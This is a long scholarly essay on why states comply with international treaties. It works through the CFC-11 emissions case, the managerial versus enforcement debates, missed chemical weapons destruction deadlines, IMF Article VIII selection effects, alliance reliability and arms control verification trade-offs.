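The members had agreed to end CFC production worldwide by 2010. They had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, since 2006. Because old foam and equipment leak the gas for decades, scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall steadily, but the fall slowed after 2012. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated that annual emissions had risen by about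 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or 25 per cent. They said changes in the upper atmosphere could account for as much as half of the apparent rise. But the increase did not seem to come from old stocks, so they inferred that somebody was making CFC-11 again without reporting it.

Later in 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers (*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*). In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where instruments recorded spikes as polluted air passed overhead. They used computer models of the weather to trace where the air had come from. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying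 chemical have been traced to China*, their estimate for eastern China rose from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 13,400 in 2014–2017. This rise accounted for between 40 and 60 per cent of the global increase. Much of the rest had no known source because large parts of the world have no such stations nearby.

The Conversation (2019) reported that the Chinese authorities had already closed some illegal plants in the preceding years. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* describes a wider crackdown that followed the studies and investigations. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000, and emissions from eastern China dropped to about 5,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the rise or lower. In a release by CIRES, an American research institute, Montzka called the episode "a major test of the Montreal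 Protocol" and said that the protocol appeared to have passed.

It did pass, though perhaps not in the way a theory of punishment would suggest. The other members never suspended China's trading rights. Other gases connected with CFC-11 production began to decline a year or two before CFC-11 itself, which suggests that production was already falling in 2017 and 2018, so some of the drop may have come before the first paper appeared in May 2018. Firms seem to have been responsible for the illegal production, which saved them money on foam. The Chinese government had little to gain by protecting them and some reputation to lose, so exposure may have been enough.

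The breach went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. It did some lasting harm, because foam in eastern China may now hold up to 112,000 tonnes more of the gas than it did before 2013, and this will leak slowly. But scientists think the world has avoided any substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer, and China gained no lead over other countries by making cheap foam. Five years of hidden work on a weapon could have decided a war. The breach was also unusually easy to detect, since foreign instruments could measure the gas in air that had drifted out of China, without any inspector entering the country. The Soviet germ-weapons programme gave off no such steady signal. Even if foreign governments had found it early, they could not have offered Moscow a substitute to buy, and there was no market for secret weapons, as there was for CFCs, that the other parties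 could have profited from closing.

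## The view that most breaches are not deliberate

If the illegal CFC-11 came from firms that the Chinese government had failed to police, no government decided to break the Montreal Protocol. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that wilful breaches of treaties are rare. They thought that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that breaches come mostly from vague wording, weak administration and the time that large changes take. Scholars call this the managerial view because its remedies are reporting, technical help and talks over disputed terms, with sanctions kept for flagrant cases.

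The best-known statement of this view is the international lawyer Louis Henkin's claim that almost all nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Chayes and Chayes note that people keep repeating this without evidence, which would be hard to collect. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes think the realist claim that states break promises whenever it suits them is just as untestable in its general form. They adopt Henkin's assumption because it is more useful for improving compliance. A realist can recommend only sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. The weakness of sanctions is a good reason to study other remedies, but it isn't evidence for Henkin's assumption.

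They also give three reasons to find this view plausible. Governments have too little time to recalculate the value of every treaty, so ministries follow existing rules by default, and an official who wants to break one has to persuade colleagues. States are also likely to find a treaty's terms tolerable, since none has to sign and they spend years bargaining over the text. Finally, other states react differently when an act breaks a legal promise. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty in force, the United States would have made some matching military move. If it had built the same system in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, relations would have soured on every subject. A realist could accept this last reason, because a state that complies to avoid a hostile reaction is still acting out of self-interest.

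### Vague terms, weak governments and slow change

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, but it did not say how wide the edge was. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably legal. Trade rules prohibited import quotas, so lawyers in the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their exports "voluntarily". In disputes like these, each side can hold its position in good faith, and usually no court has the power to settle the matter.

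Capacity matters most when a government has to control other people. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur emissions requires laws, inspectors and engineers. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. A group of experts set up by the members found that most of those that had not were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. Rich states also struggle to control their exporters. Iraq's secret nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two countries that Chayes and Chayes would have expected to control such exports best.

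A state that is on course to comply with a treaty can look like a violator if it is judged too early. The START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons allowed seven years for its reductions, and many environmental treaties begin with little more than a promise to cooperate and add limits later.

Sometimes a better rule improves compliance. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. They tightened the limits repeatedly but got only modest results because nobody could watch the captains. In 1978 they required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks to keep ballast water from touching oil. This cost the owners more, but compliance came close to 100 per cent.

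In other cases the parties keep asking the state to explain itself. They clarify the wording if the state says it is ambiguous, and offer help if the state says it lacks the money to comply. Once they have dealt with every excuse, the state must either comply or openly defy the rule, and Chayes and Chayes think open defiance is uncomfortable even for a powerful government. Their main example is another Soviet radar, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Soviet territory. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but after years of argument it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

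The examples given for this view involve more coercion than the theory suggests. The United States tied progress on new arms agreements to resolving the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Japan accepted a ban on ivory imports in 1989 after American hints of trade sanctions and a threat to move the treaty's next meeting away from Kyoto. It joined a moratorium on whaling only when the United States threatened sanctions, after years of appeals had failed. Persuasion may work partly because the state being persuaded expects coercion if it refuses.

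### How rules take root at home

The law professor Harold Koh, in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), thought that managerial accounts paid too little attention to what happens inside states. In his view, governments, companies and campaigners first dispute what a rule requires. A court, legislature or international body then interprets it, and the interpretation becomes part of domestic law and official routine. After that, a government that wants to break the rule may have to defy its own courts and overrule its officials. Firms can also become defenders of the rule, because a company that has paid to convert its factories doesn't want the government to exempt slower rivals.

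The Reagan administration's plan for a missile defence in space shows how this can work. Congress insisted that tests respect the traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each test against detailed internal rules. Chayes and Chayes say that officials applied the rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and the United States would probably not have accepted similar assurances from the Soviet Union. The routine also did not stop the United States from leaving the treaty in 2002.

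Domestic law can also work against a treaty. In 1971 Congress permitted imports of Rhodesian chrome in defiance of UN sanctions, and an American appeals court ruled the next year that Congress was free to do so. American laws protecting local residents also helped cause the United States to miss a chemical weapons treaty deadline by more than a decade. Koh's mechanism should be even weaker where courts and legislatures cannot resist the government.

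### The missed deadlines for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave members ten years to destroy their stockpiles, with interim targets and one possible extension of up to five years. It allowed nothing longer, so the final deadline was 29 April 2012, and no member could blame a breach on vague wording. The United States and Russia, which held most of the world's declared stocks, both received the full extension and still missed the deadline.

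| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stockpile | about 28,000 tonnes | about 40,000 tonnes |
| Share destroyed by the end of 2011 | 90% | 60% |
| Finished | 7 July 2023 | 27 September 2017 |
| Time past the final deadline | 11 years 2 months | 5 years 5 months |

Russia was short of money. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes each state pay for destroying its own weapons, but other states helped Russia. Asada's *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) mentions American aid and a 2002 promise by the G8 countries to raise up to $20 billion over ten years to secure and destroy dangerous weapons and materials, including chemical weapons.

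The American delay is harder to blame on incapacity. Congress had prohibited moving the weapons across state lines, so the army needed a plant at each storage site to destroy them. People living near the depots in Colorado and Kentucky objected to incinerators, and Congress told the army to look for other methods. Those two depots held the last tenth of the stockpile, and their new plants did not start work until 2015 and 2019. The United States knew the deadline but put other things first. As the richest country in the world, it could probably have finished sooner if it had been willing to burn or move the weapons over local objections.

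By late 2010, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, were already concerned that some states might miss the April 2012 deadline. The treaty allowed them to suspend an offender's rights, recommend sanctions or refer a grave case to the United Nations. Their decision of December 2011, OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012*, instead told the late states to finish "in the shortest time possible". It imposed no penalty and attributed the delay to reasons "unrelated to the commitment" of those states. Each late state had to submit a detailed plan with a completion date of its own choosing, report at every regular session of the executive council, and invite delegations to its destruction plants. Inspectors continued to verify the work. Iran, which cast the only vote against, wanted the members to recognise the situation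 as non-compliance and report it to the United Nations, according to Asada.

Both states later judged their progress by their new deadlines. DW's *Russia destroys last Cold War-era chemical weapons* (2017) reported that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the country had finished "ahead of schedule". The U.S. Department of Defense announced that it had met its commitment to finish by September 2023.

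The lenient approach did end with the weapons destroyed. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared (OPCW, 2023). But in *Train Wreck*, Koplow (2013) calls the missed deadlines a "blatant transgression" of one of the treaty's most fundamental provisions. He thinks American diplomats did their country a disservice by escaping censure, because the United States gains in the long run from insisting that everybody keep arms control treaties strictly. The American case is also weak evidence that the treaty changed anything. According to Tucker, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985, so this may be an example of the high compliance with undemanding treaties that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) describe in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

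A realist would add that nobody could punish these two states, since both could veto any action by the Security Council. But weak states got similar treatment. Albania missed its 2007 deadline, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It had not requested an extension, but it finished within three months. Libya missed the 2012 deadline after a heating unit broke down and civil war began. UN sanctions imposed over the war made this breach harder to fix, because they stopped Libya from importing parts for its disposal plant.

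### The state that hides a programme

The managerial view is weakest where a state hides what it is doing. A government that runs a secret weapons programme has the money and the engineers, and it hides the work because it understands the rule. Technical help would be useless or harmful, and the government's reports would contain only what it chose to disclose. Inspectors who verify the destruction of declared weapons learn little about undeclared ones. Less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

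Chayes and Chayes accept that some states wilfully violate agreements, but they argue that such violations are few and that coercion has its place in the worst cases. They cite Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. That count covers only one country and is little evidence of how often other states conceal violations successfully. It also measures how often hard cases arise, not how much harm they do, and a single secret weapons programme may do more harm than a thousand late reports.

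A breach that seems to result from ambiguity or incapacity may be deliberate. Some observers thought the Soviet Union had placed its earlier radars to see how the United States would respond, and that American silence encouraged it to build the one at Krasnoyarsk. The managerial causes also do not explain every ordinary lapse. Some parties failed to comply with the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution even though its terms were clear and it gave them enough time, and states with more capable governments complied no better than the rest.

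### Telling an accident from a calculation

Concealment is the most useful sign that a breach is deliberate. The United States, Russia and Libya gave notice that they would miss the 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons and kept inspectors at their plants, which a state planning to keep a usable arsenal would be unlikely to do. A breach is also less likely to be deliberate if the state gains nothing from it, and ageing shells under international guard gave the United States no advantage. Investigators can also compare violators. Breaches caused by incapacity should be most common among states with weak administrations and should stop when those states get help, while deliberate breaches should be most common where states gain most from cheating, whatever their resources.

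The American overrun fits neither description neatly. It was deliberate in the sense that officials knew their choices would break the treaty, but they were not trying to get ahead of another state. Aid would have done little, because the government already had the money. Regular reports and visits at least made it harder for the government to neglect the work.

A wrong diagnosis can be expensive in either direction. Punishing a state that cannot comply wastes the punishment and may leave it less able to comply, as in Libya. Helping a cheat gives it time and perhaps equipment. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a breach was calculated, *H* is the harm from helping a cheat, and *P* is the harm from punishing a state that could not comply. If the right response costs nothing in either case, punishment is the better choice when

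*p* > *P*/(*P* + *H*)

The other parties can make two mistakes: helping a deliberate cheat or punishing an accidental breach. If the two are equally harmful, the parties should punish when the breach is more likely than not to be deliberate. If helping a cheat would be nine times as harmful as punishing an accident, a probability above 10 per cent is enough. If it would be only a ninth as harmful, they should wait until they are more than 90 per cent sure. The threshold should be near 90 per cent for a late report on refrigerants and near 10 per cent for a suspected breakout.

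Waiting for better evidence also carries risks. The United States detected the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989. Six years of argument did little damage because the radar never went into operation. If a weapon could be ready in months, the parties might do better to offer help at once, on condition that inspectors come with it. A government that is short of money or engineers has good reason to accept, while one with something to hide has to refuse, stall or risk exposure. Refusal raises *p* but is not proof, since an honest state may have other secrets to protect.

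## Whether treaties change what states do

Governments seem to keep most treaties even when nobody punishes them, which is partly why Chayes and Chayes could recommend help and persuasion over punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that record but think it proves little. Governments choose their treaties and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so a low rate of violations may only show that they promised little. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at their concerts and at concerts in a district that made no cuts, and finds few in either. This doesn't show that the cuts did no harm, because orchestras that rehearse less can choose easier pieces.

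The important factor is therefore a treaty's depth, or how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the treaty. Because nobody can observe what the state would have done, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions when the treaty was signed or from the trend beforehand, though they admit that both estimates are crude.

### Why deeper promises need stronger punishment

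Suppose two states each promise to cut a harmful activity by *d* units. Each unit that one state cuts is worth 10 to the other, and cutting *d* units lowers a state's own payoff by *d*², because each cut is harder than the last. If both comply, each gets 10*d* − *d*². A state that cuts nothing while its partner complies gets 10*d*, so cheating gains it *d*² per period. Suppose the partner takes four periods to notice and then stops cutting for a while. Both states get nothing during that time, and then they go back to cooperating.

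| Cut that each state promises | Payoff to each if both comply | Gain from cheating for one period | Periods of punishment that cancel the gain from a four-period breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 4.0 |

Deepening the cut from 1 to 5 makes the agreement less than three times as valuable but cheating 25 times as tempting. A threat to suspend cooperation for one period would deter cheating on the shallowest treaty but not on the other two. Someone who studied only the shallowest treaty would conclude that states comply with hardly any enforcement, which is true of that treaty but not of the deeper two.

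Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

Many of the arms agreements that Downs and colleagues examined were shallow, meaning they required little that states would not have done anyway. The 1972 SALT agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The second SALT agreement required some reductions in launchers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Later treaties are harder to reconcile with their argument that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.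 The superpowers agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles in the INF treaty and to cut the warheads covered by START by 40 per cent, with little provision for punishing a breach. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so these treaties should not be measured against its old plans. This reply is more convincing for START than for INF, which the two governments signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union ended. It also risks making the theory impossible to disprove, because a change of heart could be used to explain any deep treaty that survives without penalties.

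Oil tankers provide more convincing evidence that enforcement matters. Chayes and Chayes credited a better rule for the near-perfect compliance with the requirement for separate ballast tanks. But a port could also detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and detaining it cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine. The countries around the Mediterranean reached agreement on a plan against pollution by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased.

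Downs and colleagues think that new technology, changing prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more to produce cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. But governments know much less about how to use those other causes deliberately. Downs and colleagues also suspect that leaders keep the penalties in trade agreements low on purpose, because each expects to want to break the rules at some point to help an industry at home.

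### Who signs: the IMF's Article VIII

Even when a treaty requires a lot, its members may behave differently from other states because of which states choose to join. Political scientists call this a selection effect, and the best-known argument about it concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A government that accepts the article promises to let its residents obtain foreign currency for current payments, such as imports and interest on foreign debt. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent. The Fund offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes a breach.

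Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's Articles of Agreement bars governments from restricting payments for current international transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. Between 1967 and 1997, governments that had accepted the article restricted these payments in 26 per cent of the years on record, compared with 76 per cent for governments that had not. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, tested how much of this gap came from the commitment itself. She used data on 133 countries, covering about 20 years each on average, and controlled for growth, trade shocks, the balance of payments and the time since a country's last restrictions. The estimated probability of restrictions was 0.87 for a government that had not accepted the article and 0.69 for one in the same position that had. The estimated gap peaked at 27 percentage points two years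 after a country had lifted its restrictions and had almost disappeared by the sixth year.

Simmons thinks financial markets enforce the promise, because a government that signs and then breaks it loses credibility with investors. Governments kept the promise more often when others in their region kept it, and when they had a reputation for the rule of law at home. Countries that borrowed from the Fund were more likely to impose restrictions, so the Fund probably wasn't using its loans to enforce the article.

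Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, pointed out that the Fund usually urges countries to sign after they have removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in the few years before signing. Comparing signers with non-signers is therefore like testing a drug by letting patients decide whether to take it. Simmons had controlled for economic conditions, but a government's determination to liberalise is hard to measure and could lead it both to sign and to comply.

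Von Stein therefore estimated the decisions to sign and to restrict together, allowing their unmeasured causes to be correlated. The correlation among signers was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that made them more likely to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. After correcting for this, the promise reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year of liberalisation and by almost nothing afterwards. She attributed between 31 and 95 per cent of the conventional estimate to selection. In her view, the article mainly screens out governments that do not intend to comply, because qualifying takes enough effort to deter them.

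Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. Governments may liberalise before signing because of the treaty, in which case the early change is part of its effect. Their statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein's model included a variable marking the years after signature. That variable perfectly predicts that a country has signed, and a model of this type cannot give reliable estimates when it includes one. When they reran her model without the correction for selection, the estimated effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points in the first year and from 12.9 to 16.4 in the second. Most of the difference from the original result came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time.

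They then tried to match each of 66 countries that signed with one that had not signed but had the same recent record of restrictions and a similar economy. The matching also accounted for signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. They found matches for between 42 and 47 countries, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. Signing reduced the probability of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

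This design also has a weakness. In the matched sample, the share of future signers with restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent in the four years before signing, so these countries, unlike the typical signer, had barely begun to liberalise. The Fund generally does not accept a country that still has restrictions, so a government that decided to liberalise and sign in the same year would produce the same result even if its signature had no force. The most likely reading of the whole exchange is that the promise helped some governments avoid backsliding in the first year or two, when they were most tempted to. None of the estimates shows much effect after that.

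### Results across many treaties

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much wider test in the journal PNAS in 2022. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant quantitative studies. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction.

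Outside trade and finance, the only design feature they tested that was associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, meaning a specific penalty such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues and counts against the managerial view, which relies heavily on reporting and openness. But trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, possibly because a country can raise tariffs against a violator even if the treaty doesn't specify a penalty.

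The finding of "no measurable effect" is weaker than the summary's title suggests. To compare very different outcomes, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. A Z-statistic grows with sample size as well as effect size. Trade economists can compare thousands of pairs of countries, and few security researchers have nearly as much data, so some of the gap between the fields may reflect better measurement in trade research. The review also covered only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes the SALT agreements, INF and START.

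The finding on enforcement has a selection problem too. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and those treaties would look effective even if nobody used the penalties. The researchers planned to compare treaties by enforcement mechanism before they saw the results, as their published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, shows. But the protocol counted "naming and shaming" as an enforcement mechanism, while the later summary refers to sanctions and expulsion.

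Some treaties even appeared to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, while the main trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was associated with less child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. The political scientist Yonatan Lupu looked at similar findings on other human rights treaties. According to Washington Monthly, he estimated states' preferences with a method that scholars use to place members of the US Congress on a political scale. He argued that selection probably accounts for the apparent harm.

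Poirier and Hoffman also found larger effects in studies that measured a treaty's impact from its signing than in studies that measured it from ratification or entry into force. They infer that the negotiations and the attention around them may matter more than the legal obligation. Another explanation, suggested by the IMF case, is that governments change their policy before they sign. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also seemed to do better. Downs and colleagues had suspected this, because a small group can leave out the states that would often need to break a demanding rule.

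### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Selection makes it even harder to judge the effect of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But a government that wants a bomb has good reason to stay out of the treaty or leave it.

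Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the two explanations in 2016. They used states' records of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then compared members with similarly inclined non-members. Members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. They proposed that the treaty makes states less uncertain about what others are doing, which gives them more to lose by cheating, and that domestic politics also helps keep governments in compliance.

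Other researchers have reached different results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites 13 quantitative studies with varied findings and discusses whether statistics can answer the question at all. Doubt is reasonable, partly because almost every state has joined the treaty, so the comparison depends on a handful of holdouts and on the years before other states ratified. A method based on general willingness to join treaties may also miss the most important factor, how badly a government wants nuclear weapons. If the treaty works, it should also affect non-members, since a state whose neighbours have all given up nuclear weapons has less need of its own. Comparing members with non-members would then understate the treaty's effect.

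### Allies in wartime

Few promises are harder to keep than an alliance, which can require a state to go to war. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky calculated that allies had honoured their commitments in only 27 per cent of cases. In 2000 Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell checked the treaty texts and found that many of the wars he had counted were outside what the allies had promised. For instance, a pact against one named enemy does not require help against another. When they counted only the wars between 1816 and 1944 that triggered a treaty's terms, they found that allies had kept their promises about 75 per cent of the time.

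In a 2018 article, Molly Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003, and the rate fell to about 50 per cent. It was 66 per cent before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards. States honoured 74 per cent of promises to join an attack but only 41 per cent of promises to defend an ally. That difference is not surprising, since states that plan an attack together can choose a war that suits them both.

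These figures probably make defence pacts look less reliable than they are, because attackers choose their victims. Suppose that 80 of 100 defence pacts are reliable, and that attackers test 5 per cent of the reliable pacts (4) and half of the unreliable ones (10). Allies would then honour only 29 per cent of the tested pacts, even though 80 per cent of all pacts were reliable. The Soviet Union never attacked a NATO member during the Cold War, so the count does not include the alliance's main promise as one that allies kept. Selection has the opposite effect in the IMF evidence, where it makes members look more constrained than they were.

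Leeds (2003) found that allies were more likely to break their promises if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed. This is consistent with Spinoza's view that a treaty holds only as long as the motive for it lasts. More recent research compares agreements with one another rather than members with outsiders. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* (2024) argues that how much a defence cooperation agreement achieves depends on the partners' other ties, including whether they have friends in common.

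### What would settle the argument

The SALT agreements fit the realist view, as does the lack of measurable effects from security treaties, though it doesn't prove that those treaties had no effect. The IMF evidence is harder to reconcile with the view that legal promises add nothing. Even von Stein found a 13-point effect in the first year, when no other state was threatening force. A realist could still argue that states complied for their own advantage, because investors reward governments that keep the promise.

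The tariff model and the results on enforcement mechanisms give the most support to the view that agreements can enforce themselves, although the results on enforcement mechanisms are only correlations. High compliance, the main statistic cited for the managerial view, is not good evidence for it, because shallow treaties and careful selection would also produce high compliance. The one useful example left for the managerial view is Article VIII, where signing seems to have helped for a year or two although the Fund hardly ever punished anyone.

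A better study would compare states that joined with states that stayed out for reasons unrelated to their willingness to comply. Arms treaties cannot be assigned at random, but legislatures sometimes approve or reject a treaty by a few votes, and countries on either side of such a vote may be similar in other ways. Researchers could then wait for a shock that neither group foresaw, such as a collapse in export prices, and see which governments broke the rule. A treaty organisation could test the managerial view by choosing at random which struggling members receive technical help first. Researchers could test the effect of punishment by studying treaties whose members introduced penalties years after signing, and checking whether the same states then behaved differently.

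The small number of states limits all of these designs. To halve the width of Simmons and Hopkins's confidence interval, a researcher would need about four times as many matched pairs, or roughly 180, and the world has only about 200 states. For any single treaty, much of the remaining evidence has to come from documents. Archives can show what a government planned to build before negotiations began, which is a much better baseline for measuring the depth of an arms treaty than the trend at the time of signing.

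## Whether cheating is caught in time: arms control

Archival evidence has helped explain why arms treaties are so rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because any thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to attack them. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They find the usual explanation, that each state expects the others to cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can open its bases and factories to inspectors.

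### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

In their model, one state might arm and another wants to prevent it. In each period the first state can secretly try to build a weapon, at a cost *k*, with a chance λ of succeeding. If the attempt fails, the other state has a chance τ of noticing it. An agreement saves both sides the expense of an arms race or a war. *S* is the value of that saving, and the second state can offer up to that much as a reward for restraint. *G* is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. Leaving out the small discount for one period's delay, the first state complies if

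(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. A state that cheats successfully also loses the reward, because it soon reveals its new weapon to gain bargaining power.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If a secret attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the other state needs a 22 per cent chance of noticing a failed one. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the other state needs about a 63 per cent chance of noticing a failure. A weapon that a state could finish quickly therefore needs much closer inspection.

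But inspection can also reveal too much. Inspectors may learn where to aim missiles or whom to recruit for a coup, and beyond some point their government would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. If that point comes at a 50 per cent chance of detection in this example, the two states can agree on the slower weapon with any chance of detection between 22 and 50 per cent, but they cannot agree on the faster one.

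The model also implies that if inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else, the two states could always reach an agreement, however fast one could break out and however slowly the other could respond. With perfect monitoring, a breach would leave the victim no worse off than if it had never signed, and both sides would have saved money in the meantime. Mearsheimer's worry about sudden defeat would then justify close monitoring but not refusing a deal. But this assumes that the victim responds to a breach as readily as it would have responded to an arms race. A government that has closed its own production lines, or told voters that the danger is over, may respond more slowly.

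Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest example of the trade-off. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Saddam Hussein's officials obstructed inspectors mainly at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

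The trade-off also affected which weapons states could limit between the world wars. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, which Britain opposed. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some of Britain's stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

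Negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger that inspections will expose secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not safely accept them itself. The two sides later settled on narrower access in the INF treaty, with a sensor at a factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

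Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That share makes the trade-off important, but it does not show that the trade-off caused most failures to agree. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points to political obstacles that arise before verification, since rivals must first be willing to negotiate.

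### Technologies that are hard to inspect

The danger of inspection depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify weapons by distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Outsiders need closer access to detect cheating when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

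| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Agreements with little or restricted inspection: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspection: nuclear material | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, spacecraft since about 1970 |

Nuclear technology shows why the second feature matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside. But they learn little there about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that nuclear inspections could lead to industrial espionage in the nuclear industry, but they mentioned no wider danger to their defences.

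A ban on anti-satellite weapons is hard to verify because peaceful spacecraft can also serve as weapons, and because verification can reveal sensitive information. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the talks of 1978–79, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the information disclosed by closer cooperation could create "an unacceptable risk". Talks failed again later in the decade, even as the same governments agreed on elaborate inspections for missiles.

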